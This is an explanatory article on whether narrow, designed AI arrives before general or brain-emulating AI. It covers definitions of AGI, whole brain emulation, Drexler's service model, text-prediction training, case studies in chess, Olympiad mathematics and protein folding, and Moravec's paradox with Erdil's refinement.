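# Whether narrow or non-human AI comes before human-like artificial minds

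## What counts as narrow, non-human or human-like AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that otherwise take a mind, such as playing chess, translating a letter or steering a car. For decades, researchers and onlookers have disagreed about the order in which different kinds of AI would arrive. Many expected a long run of specialised programs before any machine had a person's range of abilities. Some thought the first machine with that range would be a copy of a human brain running on a computer, while others expected engineers to design one well before anyone could copy a brain. People have also disagreed about whether machines would master reasoning before they could walk and handle objects.

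Disputes about which kind of AI will come first are easily confused because terms like "human-level" and "human-like" can refer to how narrow or broad a system's abilities are, how closely its strengths and weaknesses match a person's, or how closely its inner workings resemble a brain's. It helps to treat these as separate scales, since a system's place on one is a poor guide to its place on the others.

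### Breadth

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or one small family of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A narrow system can be very good at its own task and still be unable to do others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that even the best chess program cannot drive across town, and a self-driving car cannot make a chess move even with the board in full view of its camera. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a practical sign of narrowness is that a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure the system to make it work well again after a small change in the task or its setting.

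General-purpose models, single trained systems that handle many unrelated tasks, are towards the broad end. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and reply in text, are the familiar example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is broader still, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary a good deal, and *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine of them. OpenAI's charter ties the term to economically valuable work. The computer scientist Shane Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Mark Gubrud, who coined the phrase in 1997, also wanted the system to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, which adds inner workings to what seems to be a definition of breadth.

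Morris and colleagues prefer to define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it, and they separate how broad a system is from how well it performs. Their performance levels run from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "exceptional" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). In September 2023 they rated the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman but narrow and ChatGPT as general but only emerging, so neither can usefully be called the more advanced.

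Dividing AI into narrow and general may be too coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do everything human cognition can. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that Morris and colleagues treated generality as binary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny any sharp break between narrow and general. It is hard to see where such a break would be, and if there is none, the arrival of "general AI" can't be dated until somebody chooses a threshold.

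### Profile of abilities

Two equally broad systems can have quite different strengths and weaknesses. One way to describe the difference is to use the tests that psychologists use on people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and scores ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total. Language models get what researchers call "jagged" results. GPT-5, a 2025 model, earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also describes AI systems in terms of human cognitive abilities.

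Such a score stops at 100%, so it shows where a system falls short of an adult but not how far it exceeds one. A system with a perfect score would have every ability on the list, but its profile of abilities might still look nothing like a person's.

In a footnote to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. They think uniformly human-level performance is unlikely, except perhaps through close emulation of human brains, because software is already superhuman in many fields. A designed system would start with fast arithmetic and exact recall, and its makers would work on whatever it still did badly. By the time its weakest skill reached the human level, its strongest skills would be far above it, and someone would have to remove abilities to make the system uniformly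 human-level.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) illustrates how odd a human-level AI would look. In its example, a company unveils one, and a visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and its makers reply that most people fail too.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "strange intelligence" for systems that combine great strengths with surprising gaps, and call the kind of intelligence people have "familiar". They call a system outwardly familiar if it acts as people do in tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same cognitive mechanisms. "Human-like artificial mind" can refer to either kind of familiarity, so a forecast about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

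### Inner workings

Sorted by how they work inside, the possible routes to AGI run from pure engineering to outright copying. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes three:

- Designed AI, which Eth calls "de novo", comes from programmers who devise the algorithms themselves, without copying any particular brain.
- Brain-inspired AI, or "neuromorphic" AI, takes over certain key features of the brain's architecture.
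- Whole brain emulation starts from the scan of a particular person's brain, turns the scan into a model and runs the model on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls the result an "em".

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation. The term *neuromorphic* also varies in meaning. Eth uses it for AI based loosely on the brain's principles, whereas the Alignment Forum's entry on *Neuromorphic AI* uses it for AI with most of its functionality copied from the brain, perhaps by people who do not understand what they have copied. Here, brain-inspired AI has Eth's looser meaning, so it counts as a kind of designed AI.

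Morris and colleagues describe artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, as loosely inspired by the brain. They add that the transformer, the network design these models use, succeeds without human-like learning. That puts language models near the designed end, though they draw modestly on neuroscience.

### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) separates imitating a brain from copying one by distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

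They also put this in symbols. Let the original have an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next under inputs I and gives rise to outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer model has its own state X and its own rules F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

The model simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if its state-update rule F is also the same as the original's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules out a model that works quite differently inside and matches the original only because its output rule G adjusts the result.

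Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An em would only have to stay within the range of what its original might have done.

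Emulating a brain at a "suitable level of description" requires knowing which of its properties matter, and nobody knows that yet. Engineers do know this for old computers, so a program that emulates one can reproduce the processor and memory and ignore the electronics of each component. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, treat the choice of level for brains, from whole neurons down to individual molecules, as a matter for experiment.

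Their report keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. They differ because a diary holds far less information than it would take to specify the writer's brain, so a great many different brains could have written the same pages. More text would reduce the number of possible brains, but not to one.

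Researchers have run an experiment close to the first half of the diary thought experiment. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) reports on a version of GPT-3 with extra training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers saw Dennett's real answer to a question beside four answers from the model and had to pick his. Experts on Dennett were right 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The model contained no information about Dennett's brain beyond what his writing conveyed, and fooling specialists with short written answers is evidence only of good simulation.

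Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "minimal brain emulation" as the threshold for emulation. Its requirements cover features such as the accuracy of the connectome (the map of neurons and their synapses), the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change. Under their proposal, a model counts as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. A model that meets these requirements is a candidate, but researchers still have to compare its predictions with the biological brain to determine whether it is faithful.

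### Five systems on the three scales

| System | Breadth | Profile of abilities | Inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow | One superhuman skill and nothing else | Designed |
| Protein-structure model | Narrow | One superhuman skill, in a task few people ever attempt | Designed |
| Large language model | General-purpose | Broad but very uneven | Designed, loosely brain-inspired |
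| Language model trained on one person's writing | That of the underlying model | The person's style on top of a language model's abilities | Designed |
| Emulated human brain (hypothetical) | General | That of the person, apart from speed | Copied |

AlphaZero and AlphaFold, both from DeepMind, are easy to classify as narrow AI. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, overtook the best existing chess engine after less than a day of training. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) stresses that it did so without learning from any human games. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many superhuman systems, including AlphaFold, appear to use methods substantially different from people's.

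The model trained on one person's writing is the most likely of the designed systems to mislead, because it sounds like a particular person and so may seem the most human in conversation. The Dennett model was GPT-3 fine-tuned on Daniel Dennett's writing, and what it could and couldn't do came mostly from GPT-3.

An emulated human brain would be human-like in both profile and workings, though Shulman and Bostrom are wise to qualify this with "perhaps". Hanson has estimated that ems might generally think about a thousand times faster than people, and a mind that does a year's thinking in a working day no longer has quite a human profile. Copying a brain also doesn't guarantee a human-like mind, since an emulated fruit fly would be a copy with fairly narrow abilities.

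### The separate claims about order

"Narrow AI comes before general AI" is a claim about breadth, and testing it requires specifying a level of performance. At the level of the median skilled adult, for example, the claim is true if systems confined to one task got there before any system did so across most cognitive tasks. The ratings that Morris and colleagues published in September 2023 favour the claim, because they could name narrow systems at every level but general ones only at the lowest. However, their examples of competent narrow performance include language models writing short essays and simple code, which are general-purpose models rated on single tasks. The order for whole systems may therefore not hold task by task. The inventor Ray Kurzweil held a stronger version of the claim, that general AI comes about because narrow AI gradually broadens. Dates of arrival alone cannot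 establish this, and one would also have to trace what the general systems were built from.

The claim that abstract skills come before bodily ones concerns the order in which abilities appear, whichever systems have them. Three of the five tests for AGI proposed by the psychologist Gary Marcus can be used to check it: writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols, and working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Passing the programming and proof tests well before the kitchen test would support the claim, which would fail if robots became competent cooks first or at about the same time. The usual starting point for explaining the order is Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for machines. Announcements of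 AGI will not decide the question, because Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch, so a system could satisfy both definitions without being able to open a door.

The claim that "designed AI comes before copied brains" is about inner workings. It is true if a designed system meets a stated definition of AGI before anyone runs a validated emulation of a human brain, and false if the emulation comes first. A chatbot that passes for Dennett therefore does not count as a copy. An emulated fly would not refute the claim, which compares two routes to a mind with human range. A system that borrows heavily from neuroscience is harder to classify. Under the terms used here it counts as designed AI, but Eth treats brain-inspired AI as a separate competitor and warns that work aimed at emulation might produce brain-inspired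 AI before it produces an emulation.

Shulman and Bostrom's remark also implies that broad systems with uneven abilities will come before any system whose abilities are evenly human. A designed system with a person's range of abilities, none of them far above or below human level, would count against this ordering. So would a human emulation that arrived before every broad designed system, but general-purpose language models, which are broad and very uneven, have probably already ruled that out.

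People can combine these claims in more ways than the debate usually covers. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which emulated people do nearly all the work, and Eth notes that Hanson assumes emulation arrives long before designed AGI would have arrived without it. Someone who shares that assumption can still agree that narrow AI comes before general AI, and that machines were bound to play chess before they could cook.

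## Did general AI grow out of narrow AI?

AI could become broad in two ways, and distinguishing them helps to test Kurzweil's claim about narrow AI. Engineers could keep adding specialised systems until together they cover most kinds of work, or a single general method could take over the specialties one at a time. For work done mainly in language, events since 2019 look much more like the second, although the general method draws a good deal on research into narrow tasks.

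### General ability as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest case that general capability could accumulate from narrow systems. He describes AI as a growing stock of services, each of which does a bounded job such as translating a document or recognising a face. AI research and development also consists of such jobs, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate those too. At some point, the stock would include a service that builds new services on request. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Together, these services could do whatever people expect of AGI, although no single system would need to be general.

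Drexler, who wrote that generality is "a challenge, not a default", had several reasons to expect specialised AI systems. Companies divide work and so achieve things no individual could. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so it is efficient to learn them separately and in parallel, and Drexler thought the same would hold for machines. The AI of the time was also very fragmented, with separate networks for recognising faces and for classifying other images. He thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

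A user of such a collection would not want to search through thousands of services, so Drexler suggested a way to match them to tasks. Represent each task and each service as a long list of numbers, that is, a vector, and train the representations so that a task lies close to the services that can do it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between a task vector q and a service vector k:

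cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way and usually near 0 if they are unrelated. Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of tasks, with broad services as large tiles. When no tile covers a task, a service that builds services makes a new tile, which is slow and takes a lot of resources the first time.

Drexler's model leaves room for systems with broad knowledge. He thought a good translation service might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, even though it would only translate. He also described a 2017 translation system in which a managing component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of thousands. During training, these "experts" came to specialise in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning them. Many of today's large language models divide labour in the same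 way, but developers train the parts together as one model, whereas Drexler mostly had separate products in mind.

### How text prediction replaced separate designs

The computer scientist Richard Sutton took the opposing view in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", also published in 2019. He argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a task. Language models became the most striking example, and their training explains why one model acquired so many skills.

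Older systems were narrow partly because of their training data. A team that wanted to detect abusive comments would collect comments, pay people to label them and train a network whose only possible outputs were "abusive" and "not abusive". That network could not translate, so a team working on translation had to start again with its own data and output format. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, describe this as a stage in which every new task needed a new model, and they think such work was largely complete by 2016.

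Text prediction removes the need for labels. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to predict each token from those before it. The correct answer is whatever token comes next, so any text at all can serve as training data. For a text of n tokens, training reduces the average loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

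A large collection of text contains many tasks that nobody set up as tasks. A model has to translate to predict what follows "The French word for cheese is", do arithmetic to predict what follows "17 + 25 =", and find a plausible move to predict the next entry in the record of a chess game. Progress on any of these reduces the same loss, so a single training run improves all of them. The tasks also share skills, such as keeping track of who did what to whom, which helps with summarising, translating and answering questions. Separate systems had each needed to learn this from their own, much smaller datasets.

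A model that produces text can attempt any task whose answer someone can write down, so the output format stops being an obstacle either. The user states the task in the prompt. This took a few years to work properly. In 2018, Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model still needed further training on labelled examples for each task. OpenAI reported in 2019 that GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without this training, and in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt.

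A model that only predicts text may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a list of exam questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good responses and on people's ratings of its answers. For more recent models, they also use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on problems whose answers a computer can check. This further training applies to the whole model, so developers still don't create a separate design for each task.

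On the same account, such a model will probably be weak at skills that do little to help it predict text, because training improves a skill only to the extent that it helps with prediction. Records of chess games are a tiny share of all text, and the best way to predict them is to play like the people in them, mistakes included. Ordinary text contains hardly any examples that pair a protein's sequence with the positions of its atoms.

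### Mitchell's objection

Kurzweil and Drexler both treat narrow successes as progress towards general ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls it a fallacy to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. People had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards something much larger. She takes the name "first-step fallacy" from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Hubert Dreyfus and Mitchell both see common sense as the usual obstacle. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, make the point more cautiously, saying that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly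 from the kind people use in everyday life, and that advances in one may not apply to the other.

Some of her examples now support her objection better than others. Deep Blue supports it, since its chess knowledge contributed nothing to later language models. So does Watson, which IBM spent years trying to adapt to medicine before selling much of its health business in 2022. GPT-3 is a worse example, because the first version of ChatGPT ran on a direct successor to it. But GPT-3 could already attempt a wide range of tasks, so its history isn't evidence that narrow success leads to general ability. The objection holds up well as a claim about skills, since nobody made a general model by combining a chess program with a quiz program and extending the result.

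It is much less convincing as a claim about methods. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for the narrow task of machine translation. Engineers had used word prediction for decades to help speech recognisers choose between sentences that sound alike. General-purpose models combine the transformer and word prediction with far more data and computing power. Kurzweil was therefore right that general AI descends from narrow AI, though it inherited mostly techniques. Mitchell could reply that the resulting models still lack the common sense she had in mind, and their abilities are certainly uneven.

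### Chess and Go

The "Levels of AGI" grid from Morris and colleagues is a convenient way to lay out particular cases. Its rows are performance levels, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Zhang and colleagues reproduce it with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, in the narrow column at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and with AlphaZero and AlphaFold a row higher, at the superhuman level. Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate, and Burnell and colleagues describe the grid as a first step. The grid rates a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so a model in a low row can be far better at particular ones. The relevant measure here is the lag on a single task, the time between the first specialised system to reach a given level and the first general-purpose model to do so.

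Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second on purpose-built chips and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. This approach did not work for Go, which allows far more moves at each turn and for which nobody knew how to write a good scoring formula. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from human games and from games against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single learning algorithm and no human games. Although this method was fairly general, each player it produced was still narrow, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

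General-purpose models play chess much less well than these systems. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that put GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 1750, the level of a decent club player. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports much weaker play. Its ratings approximate those of chess.com, where the average player is rated 611 and the world's highest-rated player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated 2839. Only one of the models it tested, OpenAI's o3 on a low setting, was rated above the average player.

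These figures are hard to reconcile, probably in part because they come from different tests. *LLM CHESS* also measures how well a model follows instructions, so a model can do badly in it for reasons other than weak chess. In *Game Arena* (2026), ten leading models from February 2026 played one another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came top with a rating of 1325, and Grok 4 was rated 773. If the ratings follow the usual formula, Gemini would be expected to take about 96% of the points in a match between the two. Most of the difference arose after the opening, when the models had to find good moves in less familiar positions. The ratings are based only on games within that contest, so they don't measure how well any of the models would do against people. Newer models may well be stronger.

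By the end of 2025, the lag in chess at champion level was at least 28 years and still growing. The lag is also long at club level, where specialised programs could beat good players by the late 1970s, more than forty years before GPT-3.5. Go has received much less attention as a test of language models, and any figure for it would be guesswork.

The technology behind language models can play chess well when it is trained to. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* also describes a model from Meta's Llama family that its researchers trained on chess. They estimate its rating at 2630, which they say is stronger than about 90% of grandmasters. Like AlphaZero, it is a narrow system built with a general method. AI companies could presumably bring their main models much closer to this level with enough chess training, but they have little reason to, because Stockfish is free, runs on a phone and plays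 better than any human. The lag in chess therefore partly reflects what companies chose to work on, not just how difficult chess is.

### Olympiad mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's best school-age mathematicians work on six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants must write full proofs, and each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

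In January 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which handles only geometry. It solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, about as many as an average gold medallist. That July the company combined an improved version with AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Together they solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad and earned 28 points, one short of gold. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the proofs under the competition's rules, but this was not an official entry. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days per problem.

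General language models did better a year later. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six new problems and scored 35, the minimum for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit, and IMO coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental language model, but three former medallists recruited by the company graded that model's answers. OpenAI's result is therefore less well certified, although the company published the proofs for others to check.

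A general model first reached medal level about twelve months after specialised systems first reached silver level. At gold level there may have been no lag. About a week after OpenAI and Google announced that their models had solved five problems, Harmonic announced the same result for its Aristotle system, which also writes its proofs in Lean.

Progress was faster than one might have expected from the 2023 grid, since Morris and colleagues had listed mathematics as an example of something language models did only at the "emerging" level. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues still thought that general models were gaining expert skills extremely slowly. They proposed a halfway stage, "specialised generalist" AI, for systems that outperform 90% of skilled adults in at least one field and are no worse than an unskilled person at most other things. They named medical language models as the nearest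 candidates, but a general model with an Olympiad gold medal fits their description better.

These models still needed some specialisation in July 2025, but it took the form of further training for a general model. Google gave its version of Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions, and some general advice on how to approach Olympiad problems. Publicly available models did much worse at the time. The research project MathArena ran several of them on the same six problems, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 31%, too low for a bronze medal.

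AlphaProof drew on both narrow and general AI. DeepMind built it from a pretrained language model and AlphaZero's learning algorithm, and used Gemini to translate a large stock of practice problems into Lean. By 2024, developers were using general systems to build specialised ones, as well as the reverse.

### Protein structure

Biologists want to know a protein's shape because it largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, research groups test their methods for predicting these shapes in a blind competition called CASP, which uses proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 won in November 2020 with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

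AlphaFold 2 relies on a design made for proteins. It compares the target with related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded shape. The network combines such hints with the geometry of possible structures, and DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 known structures. A general text model can use very little of this.

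The methods behind language models have nevertheless entered the field. In 2022, researchers at Meta released ESMFold, based on a network that had learned to fill in missing amino acids much as BERT fills in missing words. ESMFold is much faster than AlphaFold 2 because it does not need to compare a protein with related ones, but it is less accurate on average. Specialised systems have also become broader. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Kurzweil had this kind of gradual broadening in mind, though so far it has stayed within molecular biology.

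Specialised models still appear to lead. No general-purpose language model is known to match AlphaFold at predicting protein structures on its own, so general models were nearly six years behind by late 2026. A general model can run AlphaFold as a tool and explain the result, but AlphaFold still makes the prediction.

### Where narrow systems last

| Task and level | First narrow success | First general success | Lag |
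|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, world champion | Deep Blue, 1997 | None by the end of 2025 | At least 28 years |
| Olympiad mathematics, silver medal or better | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini and OpenAI's experimental model, July 2025 | About 1 year |
| Protein structure, close to laboratory accuracy | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | None known | Nearly 6 years so far |

Three cases are too few to establish a law, and the lags would change with a different choice of level. The type of task seems to explain the lags better than how recent the case is. The protein case is more recent than chess, but it does not fit a pattern of general models catching up faster over time.

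Olympiad problems are written in words, and their solutions draw on many areas of mathematics covered at length in textbooks and on websites, so a general model starts with much of what it needs. Developers want it to reason well anyway, because the same training helps with programming and science. Protein structure prediction depends on specialised data and a network suited to three-dimensional geometry. Chess has plenty of data and a clear measure of success, but an inexpensive specialised program already plays it well, so developers gain little by teaching it to a general model.

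This suggests that narrow systems will last longest where the inputs and outputs are very different from ordinary language, or where a fixed task is repeated so often that speed and cost matter more than flexibility. Weather forecasting and fraud detection are plausible examples. Narrow systems are most likely to be replaced where a task that looks specialised is really general reasoning, as Olympiad mathematics turned out to be. A general model may also need more than good performance to replace them. A bank that checks millions of payments an hour, for example, would probably keep a small dedicated model even if a large language model were slightly more accurate.

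Drexler's services may therefore survive in a form he did not emphasise. When a chemist asks a general model about a protein and the model calls AlphaFold, a broad system is coordinating a narrow one, much as he described. But he expected breadth to come mainly from the number and variety of services, whereas here the general model already has most of it and calls specialised systems for the few things it does badly.

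## Does the evolutionary age of a skill predict when machines acquire it?

General-purpose models have overtaken narrow systems mostly in work that people do with words and symbols, while robots still struggle with chores a child can manage. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but not one-year-olds at perception and mobility. This was the original version of what is now called Moravec's paradox.

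Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain evolved over about a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had around ten thousand times as long to improve perception and movement. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older, unconscious skill supports it.

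On this argument, a machine reaches human level when it matches people, so the standard is low for skills that evolution never refined. Someone doing long multiplication uses billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, so even an early computer could easily do better. Neurons of the same kind are well suited to seeing and walking, so the standard for those skills is very high. On this view, reasoning isn't intrinsically difficult and only seems so because people are new to it.

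### Brooks's timeline

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, based a research programme on similar reasoning. His 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation" dates the first single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million, mammals to 250 million and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. On these dates, about 84% of the time since the first cells had passed before vertebrates appeared. Brooks inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to stay alive.

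Brooks therefore stopped trying to program reasoning and built simple robots that could operate in real rooms. Most robots of the period used their sensors to build an internal model of the world, planned with the model and then moved. Brooks connected sensing to action directly, in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer kept working if the ones above it failed. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 retrospective that shares its title with Brooks's paper, quotes his description of evolution as things that get "built up and accreted over time" and his admission that combining simple behaviours is not guaranteed to succeed.

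In *Robots That Rove* (1985), Moravec argued that intelligence seems to follow from mobility, and that mobile robots were the most likely way to solve problems such as common-sense reasoning. A few years later, in *The Universal Robot*, he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and thought a thousandfold increase in computing power could bring them to the level of reptiles within a decade.

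Taken alone, Moravec's paradox suggests that machines will reason before they walk, because it ranks skills by difficulty. But Brooks and Moravec also thought that machines would need the evolutionarily older skills before they could reason well about the everyday world, which suggests the opposite order. Language models are strong evidence against this second idea. They learned mostly from text, and they can answer everyday questions and write mathematical proofs without ever having controlled a body. The models may have acquired the older foundations indirectly, since text records what people with bodies have learned, but engineers still didn't have to build a machine with the older skills first.

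### Erdil's refinement

Ege Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, that a skill's age alone is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil tried to say more exactly which skills should be hard to automate.

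He starts with the brain's computing power, which he puts at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so learning everything an adult knows takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest AI systems already match or exceed this, and they learn from much more data than any person sees. If they are still worse at some tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks. (The genome is far too small to store what an adult has learned, so Erdil thinks selection improved the brain's design and its way of learning.)

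He then argues that the brain's algorithms should be best for skills that meet three conditions. The skill must be old, because selection works slowly. Being better at it must have helped animals survive and reproduce. There must also have been room for improvement, since extra time is useless once a design is as good as it can get. Perception and movement meet all three conditions. Basic communication fails the second, because an unusually good communicator gains little when everyone around it communicates badly. General reasoning fails the first because it is too recent.

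More data can make up for worse algorithms. Erdil therefore expects a skill to resist automation longest if it is old, has been strongly shaped by natural selection, and is one that machines can't practice much more than a person does in a lifetime. Language evolved fairly recently and text is extremely abundant, so he isn't surprised that fluent chatbots came before capable household robots.

Nobody can measure past selection on a skill directly, so Erdil suggests using the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training as a proxy. Strong selection should leave everyone about equally good at the skill. He notes that nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. He thinks Moravec's paradox surprises people because they judge a task to be easy when everyone does it about equally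 well.

Sprinting and chess show both the appeal of the proxy and its problems. The 100-metre record is 9.58 seconds and a healthy young adult might take 15, so the best runner is less than twice as fast. On the chess.com ratings given earlier, Magnus Carlsen is 2,228 points above the average player, who could expect to score about one point in 370,000 games against him. But Carlsen has spent his life on chess, and most jobs have almost no data comparing people with equal training. Seconds and rating points also aren't measured on a common scale. And selection doesn't always make a trait uniform. The geneticist David Houle found in 1992 that traits closely tied to reproductive success, such as fertility, often vary more relative to their average than traits such as body size. Erdil offers the proxy as only one signal among many.

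He expects machines to take on four kinds of work early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs neither a body nor a human artist, and the parts of senior management that can be done remotely. He expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to come later because their work depends on dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he doesn't put them in the later group on that basis because they don't need unusual motor skills.

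### The forecast for desk work

AI has progressed in mathematics much as Erdil expected. Within seven months of his article, general models had reached gold-medal standard on Olympiad problems. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an automatic test scores them. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Erdil had worried that good data would be scarce in mathematics, but thought that paid experts and synthetic data could probably overcome the shortage.

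Software also fits the forecast, though it was easier to predict than it may seem. In October 2024, two months before the article, Google's chief executive said that AI was generating over a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. During 2025 several companies began to sell agents that edit a program, run it and correct their own mistakes. Early results were mixed. The research organisation METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half, and found that the tools made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger ones that followed.

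Whether machines have acquired creative skills depends on whose judgement counts. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that ordinary readers couldn't reliably tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets, and on average rated ChatGPT's higher. In November 2025 a song by an AI-generated act topped a Billboard chart of country downloads, where a few thousand sales can be enough to reach first place. Machines can clearly produce writing and music that people enjoy, but a song's popularity doesn't show whether they can write a novel that critics admire, which is a harder question.

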